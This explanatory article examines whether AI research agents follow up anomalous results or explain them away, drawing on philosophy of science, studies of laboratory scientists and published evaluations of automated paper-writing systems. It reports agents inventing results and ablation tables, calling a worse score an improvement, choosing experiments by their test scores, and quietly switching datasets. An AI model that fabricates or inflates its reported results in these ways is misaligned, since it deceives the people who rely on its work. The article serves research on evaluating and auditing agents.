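# Do AI research agents follow up anomalies or explain them away?

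## What an anomaly is and what a researcher can do with one

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out research with little or no human help. Its base model is a language model, a program trained to produce text. The model states a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, reads the result, and chooses the next step. At the end, it writes up the findings, sometimes as a complete scientific paper. The software around the model is called the scaffold, and it consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that calls the model again after every result. The trace is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, and their results.

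The model and the scaffold both affect how an agent handles evidence, so Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of an agent as a test of the two together. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a small attempt to separate their effects. The experiment kept the prompts, tools and stopping conditions fixed on one task and changed only the base model, with three runs for each of three OpenAI models. The weaker models proposed fewer hypotheses and could not develop them over successive rounds of refinement. Findings about agents are therefore findings about the particular models and scaffolds tested.

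The trace matters because the outcome of a run may not show what happened during it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list several ways a pass-or-fail score alone can mislead, including shortcuts that inflate it. A finished paper can mislead too, because a report of success reads the same whether no contrary result occurred or the agent passed over one.

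### From surprise to revision

An agent's working hypothesis is the claim it is currently testing or defending. An anomaly is a result that the working hypothesis, or the framework behind it, gave no reason to expect. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, the psychologists Chinn and Brewer (1993) include both data that clearly conflict with a theory and data that the theory does not explain. Some anomalies are artifacts, caused by a fault in the measurement, the code or the data rather than by the thing under study. A null result, in which a test finds no reliable effect, is an anomaly only if the hypothesis predicted an effect. A null result does not by itself prove that there is no effect, since the test may have been too small or too noisy to find one.

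Suppose an agent is testing a new method for training image classifiers. It hypothesizes that the method raises accuracy, and accuracy does rise on two of three image datasets, but it falls by two points on the third. The agent can fail at any of the four steps from this result to a new hypothesis: noticing the anomaly, checking whether it is an artifact, tracing it to a cause, and revising the hypothesis.

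An agent notices an anomaly when its reasoning acknowledges that the result doesn't match the prediction. (Applied to an agent, words like "notice" and "accept" describe what is in the trace and imply nothing about inner experience.) The alternative is evidence non-uptake, in which the agent obtains the result but doesn't use it in later reasoning. For example, the two-point fall appears in the trace, but the agent's next step is a plan to try the method on bigger models.

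Checking for an artifact usually means rerunning the experiment or inspecting the code. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, describes the main difficulty in analysing results as telling signal from noise without succumbing to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. *InquiTree* (2026) measured how often agents check by occasionally giving them plausible but false experimental results and counting a result as spotted if the agent's very next action was to redo the study. This measure is narrow, since it would count an agent that inspected its code first as having missed the false result and give a perfect score to one that reran everything out of habit. Agents appeared to grow more cautious as the environment became more random, but the paper concludes that a longer context does not make detection reliable and may encourage agents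 to favour a coherent story over vigilance.

To trace an anomaly to its cause, an agent has to change one thing at a time until the effect appears or disappears, rather than just name a cause. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents experimented on simple equations with several variables. Agents without guidance often changed several variables at once, so they could not isolate a single cause.

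Belief revision means changing or dropping a stated hypothesis because of evidence. The system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* shows this step by attaching a confidence value to each hypothesis. In one materials task, it proposed an electronic mechanism that was plausible from textbook knowledge, with a confidence of 0.50, and lowered that to 0.14 after contrary evidence. Its confidence in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

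An agent may notice an anomaly and still not revise its belief. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) classifies the failed runs of a simple agent on two sets of discovery tasks. In roughly a quarter of the failures on each set, the agent recognised the conflicting evidence but kept its belief. On one set, the most common fault came earlier, when the agent made claims that its own data did not support, for example by misreading or inventing outcomes. These figures are shares of failed runs by one agent on one small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so they do not measure how often agents in general fail to revise their beliefs.

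An agent can also go wrong after the research is over, by reporting a stronger or more positive result than its own data support. This is inflated success, and it can happen even when every earlier step of the investigation went well.

### Seven responses

Chinn and Brewer drew their classification from the history of science and from studies of schoolchildren and students. They argue that anyone who meets an anomaly has to decide, openly or not, whether to accept the data, whether an explanation is available, and whether the theory must change. They found seven plausible combinations of these decisions. The table shows what each would look like for the agent with the image classifier.

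| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains the data? | Changes the theory? | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Plans the next experiment as if accuracy had risen everywhere |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | Blames an unlucky random seed |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Declares medical scans to be outside what the method is about |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Lists the fall as an open problem and carries on |
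| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Reads the fall as the method's healthy refusal to memorise wrong labels |
| Change the periphery | Yes | Yes | Partly | Keeps the claim but adds that small collections need longer training |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drops the claim and attributes the earlier gains to extra training time |

One anomaly can draw several of these responses in turn. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues reported an unusual amount of iridium in the rock layer that marks the end of the Cretaceous, and took it as evidence that a meteor or comet had caused the mass extinction. Chinn and Brewer recount that palaeontologists at a later conference on extinctions did not mention iridium, although Alvarez was present. Other scientists accepted the measurement but suggested that the metal had seeped down from the limestone above.

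Rejecting anomalous data is the response that most resembles good practice. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. But it is easy to reject correct data without a good reason. In a study of a chemistry class that Chinn and Brewer cite, 45% of the students whose correct data contradicted their beliefs attributed the data to error, and nearly half of those gave only a vague reason or none. According to Chinn and Brewer, people are more likely to change their theories when the old belief is less entrenched, a plausible alternative is available, and the contrary data are credible, unambiguous and repeated.

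In a later experiment, Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the seven categories and added an eighth, professed uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The categories describe human responses, but they may also suit language models, because the agents in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* had faults resembling those of human learners, including a possible confirmation bias. Using the categories to sort traces requires only that the agents behave similarly to humans.

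Explaining away can take the form of more than one item on this list. It means keeping a hypothesis by giving an untested or false reason to discount a contrary result. The agent that blames the random seed explains the result away if it stops there, but if it reruns the experiment with ten new seeds, it has tested its conjecture.

### Why logic does not settle the matter

An agent, or a person, can nearly always find such a reason, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why at the start of the twentieth century. No hypothesis yields a prediction alone. The agent's hypothesis *H* predicts higher accuracy only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *Aₙ*: that the code pairs each image with the right label, that the comparison model received equally careful tuning, that the test images did not leak into the training set, and so on. The inference runs as follows:

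(*H* and *A*₁ and … and *Aₙ*) implies *P*. 
*P* is false. 
Therefore at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *Aₙ* is false.

The argument does not show which one. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by making drastic enough changes to other beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

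It does not follow that every way of resolving the anomaly is equally good. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that this conclusion confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Quine thought that people normally make the smallest change, to the least central belief, that restores agreement with experience. This practice is sensible, and it favours the existing theory. Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy show that it can turn out well or badly.

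In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier on the causes that had been proposed: resistance from the ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, or a law of gravity that weakened at great distances. Le Verrier pursued the unknown planet and calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Adding a planet changed an auxiliary assumption and saved Newton's theory.

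Mercury presented a similar difficulty. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slowly. Berche and Medina tabulate twentieth-century figures that put the observed shift at 5,599.74 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow turning of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,026 of these and the pull of the other planets for about 532. Roughly 43 remain, less than one per cent of the total. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives earlier estimates of this remainder as 38 by Le Verrier in 1859 and 42.95 by Simon Newcomb in 1882.

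Le Verrier did consider whether the discrepancy was an artifact. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), a history of his work, relates that he could not believe that observers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini had made errors of several minutes. He then proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, the same kind of explanation that had worked for Uranus. When a country doctor named Lescarbault reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier examined his instruments, questioned him closely, and announced the planet, Vulcan, in January 1860. Astronomers looked for Vulcan at successive eclipses until 1908, but it did not exist. The astronomer Asaph Hall instead proposed changing Newton's law, showing that gravity falling off with distance to the power 2.00000016, rather than 2, would produce the missing arcseconds. As Berche and Medina note, the same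 exponent gave wrong results for other planets. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave 43 arcseconds without any new planet.

Vulcan was as reasonable a proposal in 1859 as Neptune had been in 1846, and arguably more so, since the method had just succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two cases to show that Duhem's own answer, that scientists should rely on good sense, is of little help. We can ask that a researcher's explanation have consequences and that somebody look for them. Vulcan had to cross the face of the Sun at certain times, and Hall's law had to work for Venus as well as Mercury. Le Verrier later did less well by this standard, adjusting the orbit each time a predicted transit failed to appear. Most Newtonian astronomers held the anomaly in abeyance (Chinn and Brewer use this as their example of that response), which was defensible while no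 alternative fitted the rest of the solar system. Explaining an anomaly is therefore wrong only when the explanation goes untested, and a false explanation that could have survived an honest search is an ordinary mistake.

### What molecular biologists do

To judge agents, we need some idea of how often working scientists meet anomalies and what they do next. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn note that in historical case studies, some famous scientists made a habit of pursuing surprises, while others ignored them. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed scientists more directly. He spent a year in leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recorded their weekly meetings, where scientists presented new results and colleagues argued over them.

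*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest count of unexpected results. It covers 165 experiments and 417 results from twelve meetings in three laboratories. Of those results, 223 (53%) went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists at first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 (12%). They followed up 154 of the 223, and in 84 cases the unexpected result came back. For those 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations (61%) and 33 methodological ones.

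An agent that first blames its code for a surprising number is therefore doing what these scientists did almost nine times in ten. Their caution was often warranted, since 70 of the 154 follow-ups did not reproduce the anomaly, and in interviews they cited the high rate of experimental error in their field. A better figure to compare agents against is the share of anomalies that the scientists followed up, which was 69%. Theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%, but 61% is not the rate at which scientists gave up a theory, because replication had already filtered out many weak results and a theoretical explanation could draw on an existing model as well as a revised one.

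Fugelsang and colleagues also ran a controlled version with 32 students, who judged whether a pill caused happiness after reading a plausible, neutral or implausible account of how it might work. The students gave less weight to strong data when the account was implausible. This difference remained statistically significant until they had seen 40 cases. Repetition seems to weaken the bias in novices as well as professionals.

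Dunbar's earlier *How scientists think* suggests that scientists are far more receptive to surprises. Four meetings of one laboratory covered 70 experimental conditions, of which 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected ones, and 30 were exploratory, with no predicted result. Dunbar divided the presenters' discussion of unexpected findings into blocks of reasoning and classed 161 as theory-building and only 18 as explaining away. Eight of the ten findings that contradicted a hypothesis led to new hypotheses. These results contrast with the 88% of anomalies first blamed on method. Part of the difference must come from the unit of counting, because one interesting finding can generate many blocks of reasoning, and from Dunbar's choice of a laboratory with many unexpected results. The 88% figure comes from a larger count and is the safer benchmark. Both analyses cover successful laboratories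 in a single field, so they set a high standard rather than an average one.

Dunbar found that even these scientists ignored some unexpected results early in a project, when the results affected only an auxiliary assumption made to get the experiment working. Late in a project, they paid attention to such results too.

In one of the recorded meetings, the group revised not only a hypothesis but also its concepts, meaning the categories or units in which a question is posed. A post-doctoral researcher had expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to travel to the heart, and cells that cause a joint disease to travel to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. The group had assumed that a single mechanism brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there. During the discussion they split it into two, one for entry and one for the onset of disease, and had to change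 other concepts to match. Dunbar later asked the researcher four times, over nine months, how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the analogies or the shared reasoning recorded on the tape.

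## Failures written up as successes: The AI Scientist and other automated paper writers

The molecular biologists Dunbar recorded had to present surprising results to colleagues, who argued over them, but an agent that writes its own papers has only the checks its scaffold provides. The best-known early agent of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024. It does machine-learning research, where every experiment is a computer program. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that a finished paper costs less than $15 to produce.

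The 2024 results are dated, since The AI Scientist ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which have been replaced by far stronger ones. The papers it wrote are still useful because Lu and colleagues published them with the code and logs, so anyone can check what the system wrote against its results.

### From idea to review

A person starts the process by supplying a template, a small working program that trains a standard model and plots the results. The system then works through four stages:

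1. The base model proposes ideas, each with a plan for experiments. It searches an online database of papers and drops ideas that closely resemble published work.
2. A coding assistant, Aider, edits the template to carry out the plan. After each completed experiment, it receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
3. Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes and figures, under instructions to use only real results.
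4. A reviewer built on GPT-4o reads the paper's text, scores it by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The scaffold has no step dedicated to looking for contrary results, though one could be noticed in the notes, during the writing or in the review. If an experiment crashes or runs out of time, the scaffold sends the error back to Aider, which gets up to four more attempts. An experiment that finishes with a surprising number doesn't trigger these retries. If the base model doesn't flag the number in its notes, the writing stage has little other information to work from.

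The reviewer comes last and doesn't see the code, logs or figures. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, and its decisions were about as accurate as human reviewers' (65% against 66%, giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight). That test measures agreement with past decisions rather than the ability to find errors.

### A worse score reported as an improvement

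Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the generated papers, which was about diffusion models. These models learn to produce data by removing noise step by step. The system proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and having the network learn how much weight to give each. It tested this on four sets of points in a plane, including one shaped like a dinosaur and one shaped like two crescent moons. It scored the results by estimating the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generated points depart from the true distribution, with zero being a perfect match.

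On the dinosaur, the score fell from 0.989 to 0.862:

(0.989 − 0.862) / 0.989 = 0.128, an improvement of 12.8%.

On the moons, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093:

(0.093 − 0.090) / 0.090 = 0.033, a deterioration of 3.3%.

The system described the second result as a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)". It got the size of the change right but the direction wrong, although it had interpreted the dinosaur score correctly in the same paper. Lu and colleagues checked the main numerical results against the logs and found that they matched, so the error was entirely in the reporting and this is a clear case of inflated success.

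The paper could easily have reported that the method helped on the dinosaur and made no difference, or a slightly harmful one, on the moons. A change of 0.003 may be chance, and a few reruns with different random seeds could have settled that. If the difference had held up, it would have been useful to investigate why the method suits one shape and not another. The system had no reason to do so once it had labelled both changes as improvements.

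Lu and colleagues attribute the error to the system's tendency to put a positive spin on negative results. They list its difficulty comparing the size of two numbers as a separate failing, but that could also explain the error. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the cause is difficulty with numbers, the system should sometimes report a real improvement as a failure, so counting the errors in each direction across many papers would help to decide.

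The paper's explanation for its successes was also doubtful. The branch for fine detail was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but a coding error left the input at its original size. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network improved because its two branches specialised, as in a known design called a mixture of experts, and they say the claim about shape and detail needs more rigorous study. They were impressed that the system had responded to poor early results by refining the part of the network that sets the weights. This was a limited response to contrary evidence, because the system adjusted the method until the score improved but did not revise the hypothesis.

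The automated reviewer gave the paper a 5, a point below the average for accepted NeurIPS papers, and recommended rejection. The weaknesses it listed included thin theory, heavy computing requirements and simple datasets, but not the mislabelled score.

Some errors came from the instructions. An early writing prompt told the system to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any ablations, it sometimes invented a whole table of ablation results. Lu and colleagues say they fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

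Anomalies can also be favourable. In some of the language-model projects, the system's changes leaked information about upcoming text to the model that was supposed to predict it. The scores improved impressively, but the improvement was an artifact of the leak. A researcher who questions only disappointing results will miss such errors.

### An impossible result and a one-second saving

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first thorough outside test of the AI Scientist, reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They used it with GPT-4o on one problem, reducing the energy that recommender systems use, and gave it one small dataset of film ratings. It attempted twelve ideas, ten of its own and two of theirs. Five failed because it could not fix errors in its code.

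That failure rate tells us little about how agents handle anomalies, since a program that never runs produces no result to misreport. The seven experiments that did run each led to a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

One of the seven concerned cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts by dividing the data into *k* parts and testing on each in turn. A variant, e-fold cross-validation, saves energy by using a smaller number of parts, *e*, chosen as the work proceeds. The system planned to try values of *e* from 2 to 5, but its code kept *e* at 2 throughout and did not rerun the ordinary method for comparison. The variant then appeared to perform better than the original, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold cross-validation can by design save energy but not perform better. This was a very strong sign of an artifact, but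 the system did not go back to its code.

In another paper, the system claimed an energy-efficient algorithm based on a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, which is under 1%, even though memory use had gone up. It did not discuss whether the one-second difference was more than chance or how the extra memory use affected the claim. It also reported more accurate predictions, which Beel and colleagues found odd for a change meant to reduce energy use, and did not explain them.

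The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious flaws, including the faulty experiments. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything doesn't help an agent decide which results to recheck. Beel and colleagues used one dataset and one template, so their percentages may not apply to other subjects. Still, the two cases show the system reporting results that its own data gave reason to doubt.

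### How contrary runs disappear

A system can also omit a contrary result by running many experiments and reporting only the best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems for this and three related faults. One was Agent Laboratory, an open-source research assistant that can also work alone. The other was The AI Scientist v2, a later version of Sakana's system that needs no template and explores many variants of an experiment at once, as branches of a tree.

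They invented a task so that it could not be in the base models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples.

To test for selective reporting, the researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 completed projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original set, the candidate with the best scores on the training and validation data also had the best score on the test data, which should stay hidden until the end. In the altered set, the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the candidate that was worst in training had the best test score. They then ran each system's own selection mechanism 200 times per condition to pick a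 winner.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced the choice in both systems, heavily so in The AI Scientist v2, which selected the worst candidate in nearly half the trials. Random picking would have selected it 20% of the time. A program that does worst on the examples it learned from and best on examples it has never seen is an anomaly, and an experienced researcher would suspect a bug, but the selection mechanism often picked it. In ordinary projects the scores usually agree, so the bias will matter less often than the altered set suggests. When it does matter, the better-supported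 runs never reach the writing stage, so the agent has nothing to explain away.

Luo and colleagues looked for leakage of test data by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels, so a score obtained without leakage could not go much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The systems' instructions did not mention the flipped labels, but they gave these figures as the best results to date.

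The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, with three scores of 100%, one of 97.5% and one of 80.3%. In these runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, but it had not looked at the test labels. Its papers sometimes did not mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one point, after testing on a subset. In another run it used invented data to save time. Neither paper disclosed the change. A perfect score on a problem where the best known result is 80% should have led to a check of the data.

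The other two tests found milder problems. The AI Scientist v2 chose 18.0% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw no earlier results, and 47.1% when it saw the best scores to date. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. In the test for misleading metrics, the researchers offered two equally valid measures and made the results look worse on one of them. When the shape-based measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse-looking result, so carelessness is a better explanation than deliberate selection of the better-looking result.

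Luo and colleagues then tested how well a reader could detect these faults. They gave a language model 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without, and asked it to tell them apart. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, it caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code.

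The gain is large, but the auditor still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of those it flagged would actually have a fault. The researchers also had to insert some of the faults by hand, including data leakage, because they rarely or never occurred naturally, and inserted faults may be easier to find. Even so, the comparison shows that a paper can hide most of what matters about how an agent handled contrary results.

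### Results with no experiment behind them

In the failures described so far, the agents misreported results they had. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Chen, Xiong and colleagues found that agents often reported results they didn't have. Their benchmark consists of 201 research tasks from workshops at major machine-learning conferences. For ten of these tasks, they had Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments. In eight, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

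In the traces, the agent typically ran into an error or a missing software package, failed to fix it, and generated plausible numbers to fill the gap, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. An instruction to report only observed results worked for Lu and colleagues, but such instructions were not enough here. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent prioritizes a complete-looking product over a correct one.

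Human reviewers caught some of the fabrications because the numbers made no sense. One noted that random sampling should have scored close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The automated judge, which could also read the code and logs, caught more. It gave the experiments an average soundness score of 3.7 out of 10, compared with 4.4 from the human reviewers.

Chen and colleagues also ran The AI Scientist v2 on the ten tasks, using the model o4-mini, and compared it with their own agent. Invented results appeared in almost all of The AI Scientist v2's papers and in more than half of the other agent's, and so did descriptions of methods that the code did not contain. Language models flagged cases and people then verified them, so the count may miss errors that the models overlooked. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, chosen by hand and mostly about trustworthy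 AI.

A failed run is informative, since it means the hypothesis remains untested. An agent that hides the failure with invented data loses that information and any chance of finding an anomaly, because numbers made up to support a claim will not contradict it.

### Three failures and one negative result

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the research company Lossfunk to turn an idea into a finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, evaluated the output and outlined papers, while Claude Code wrote the code and the text. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth led to one of the 48 papers that Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work with AI first authors, accepted from 254 valid submissions.

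Trehan and Chopra found that their agents reported success despite clear failures and exaggerated the importance of their findings, which they call overexcitement. One agent took an error of exactly zero as validation of its hypothesis, though it was a sign that something had broken. During writing, Claude Code described its work as the first ever in a field or as a seminal contribution, regardless of the results.

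Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the evaluating agent reading Claude Code's summaries of its own experiments instead of the raw logs. Any optimism in the summaries passed into the evaluation and then into the paper. They recommend giving evaluators the raw output, which is easy to do in any scaffold. They also suspect a deeper cause, that language models are trained on human ratings, which rewards agreeable answers, but they did not test this.

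In the most striking case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method they meant to improve on, was performing 95% below its known level. If the published baseline scored 1,000 points and the agents' copy scored 50, a new method that scored 100 would seem twice as good but would still be 90% below the published score. Trehan and Chopra class this as a lack of domain knowledge rather than overexcitement. The distinction is reasonable, because the agents carried on without using the low score, which is evidence non-uptake, rather than putting a favourable gloss on it.

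The evaluating agent did catch some problems. One project was to combine a planning method with a model of an uncertain environment. Training was so slow that Claude Code replaced the planner with a simpler technique but kept the original name. The evaluator called the name a misnomer and asked for the change to be documented. It also correctly noted that the experiment could not show whether the new method or the baseline was better, because both had a failure rate of zero on the chosen test, a simple game about crossing a frozen lake.

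The published paper did grow out of a failed hypothesis. The agents set out to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a language model to ignore its safety training. They planned to use semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of zero, and the value rises as the answers spread over more groups. The hypothesis was that jailbreaks create a conflict inside the model and so produce inconsistent answers with high entropy.

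The first experiments did not support the method, and the project then shifted from testing whether it works to explaining why it fails. The explanation was that a well-trained model refuses harmful requests in nearly identical words, so the entropy of its responses is low and the detector classifies the prompt as harmless. Better safety training therefore makes the detector worse. The conference's human reviewer judged that the paper identified a clear and reproducible failure.

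This counts as following up an anomaly, since a failed prediction led to a search for its cause and to a different claim. It is less clear how much credit the agents deserve. Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design and execution. But people chose the idea, gave extra prompts during the experiments and toned down the claims in the draft. A batch of degenerate output in the same project also went unflagged until a person stepped in. Four projects are too few to show how often agents would recover from a failed hypothesis in this way.

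### The 2026 version

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) presents the original AI Scientist alongside the system that needs no template. The newer system writes its own starting code and works in four phases: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. Within each phase it tries many variants in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising one to carry forward. A second model that can read images checks the figures, which the 2024 system could not process.

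These changes give the system more chances to find a bug, but it defines a bug narrowly. The scaffold marks a variant as faulty if its code crashes or if the image-reading model flags a problem with a figure, for example that it is misleading. A variant that passes both checks but contradicts the hypothesis is not marked as faulty.

With the organisers' consent, the researchers also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, where human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The team withdrew it as planned.

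That paper shows that the system can report a failure as a failure when the setting rewards it. The workshop was devoted to ideas that had not worked, and the researchers had given the system that theme, so claiming success offered little advantage. People also filtered the outputs at each stage, partly by whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so the result does not show how often the system would produce an honest and correct paper without their help. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

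The *Nature* paper also finds that newer base models produce better papers, but it bases this on the automated reviewer's scores. Luo and colleagues showed with their own auditor that judging from the paper alone can miss the faults that matter here. The agents of late 2026 provide better evidence on whether newer models report more honestly, and they mostly do when they work on open questions for days.

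Lu and colleagues still report naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods, errors in the experiments, duplicated figures and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. In 2024 they suggested having a second, adversarial agent check the code, and agents in a community of 936 have since done such reviews.

An automated paper writer can easily report an incorrect implementation as a success, because it may describe the method it planned rather than the one it ran. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two examples from The AI Scientist v2. In one, the paper described simulations with MadGraph and Pythia, standard programs in particle physics, but the code fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. In the other, the paper claimed to simulate quantum computing with realistic noise, but the code contained no noise model. *One Reflection Is Not Enough*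 also introduces SAGE, a system that checks the numbers in a paper's tables against the experiments that ran. SAGE does not check the description of the method, so a paper with correct numbers can still describe an experiment that never ran.

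## 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains: how often evidence changes a belief

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied traces from eight scientific domains to learn how agents treat contrary results before they write anything up. Their framework, Corral, connects agents to mostly simulated laboratory tools and scores the agents' answers. After more than 25,000 runs, they concluded that agents routinely ignore evidence and seldom revise their beliefs. The rates behind that conclusion come from about 620 of the runs and depend heavily on what counts as ignoring evidence.

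### Eight domains and an unknown solution

| Type of task | Domain | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Molecular simulation | Simulate a material to predict its properties |
| Workflow | Surface construction | Place a molecule on a crystal surface for a catalysis study |
| Workflow | Property prediction | Train a model that predicts the energies of crystals |
| Workflow | Atomic force microscopy | Operate a real microscope and analyse its scans |
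| Strategic | Retrosynthesis | Plan a route to a target molecule from chemicals on sale |
| Hypothesis-driven | Spectroscopy | Work out a molecule's structure from its spectra |
| Hypothesis-driven | Ion identification | Find out which metal ions a solution contains |
| Hypothesis-driven | Circuit inference | Reconstruct a hidden network of resistors from measurements |

In a workflow task, the agent has to correctly follow a well-defined path to the solution. In a hypothesis-driven task, it has to form conjectures about something hidden and design experiments to distinguish between them. Retrosynthesis falls in between because the agent has to search through many possible routes.

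The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They ran each model in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, it sends tool requests through a built-in interface. The scaffolds are otherwise the same.

Ion identification resembles a school chemistry practical, in which the agent tests a sample and then lists the ions it believes are present. It can add reagents, filter off a solid, measure acidity, hold a sample in a flame, and look up the colours of known compounds. A program computes each result from thermodynamic data, so the agent can try any sequence of steps. The sample is limited and each flame test uses up a millilitre, which penalises redundant experiments.

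The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry. The hardest has 15 or more, including some that react alike, such as silver and mercury. Using ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on the easiest version and 28% on the hardest, while GPT-4o scored 6% and 0%.

### From trace to graph

Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. They left out the other scaffold because its traces do not contain explicit reasoning steps. The method works as follows:

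1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labels what happens in each message. A hypothesis is a claim the agent could revise, a test is an action that seeks information, and a judgment is an interpretation of a result. Every reply from a tool counts as evidence.
2. The labeller adds a commitment where the agent seems to have settled on an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support.
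3. In a second pass, the labeller draws arrows between these items. An arrow can mean that a test addresses a hypothesis, that a test produced a piece of evidence, that evidence informs or contradicts a claim, that two hypotheses compete, or that one hypothesis updates to another. The labeller must support each arrow with a quotation and leave out any it is unsure of.
4. A program searches the finished graph for set patterns. Evidence non-uptake, for example, is a piece of evidence with no arrow leading from it to any judgment, hypothesis or commitment.

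An invented trace shows how the scoring works. Suppose that a solution contains one metal, which must be silver, lead or barium.

| What happens | Label | Arrows leading from it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent measures the acidity: pH 4 | Test 1, evidence 1 | None from the evidence |
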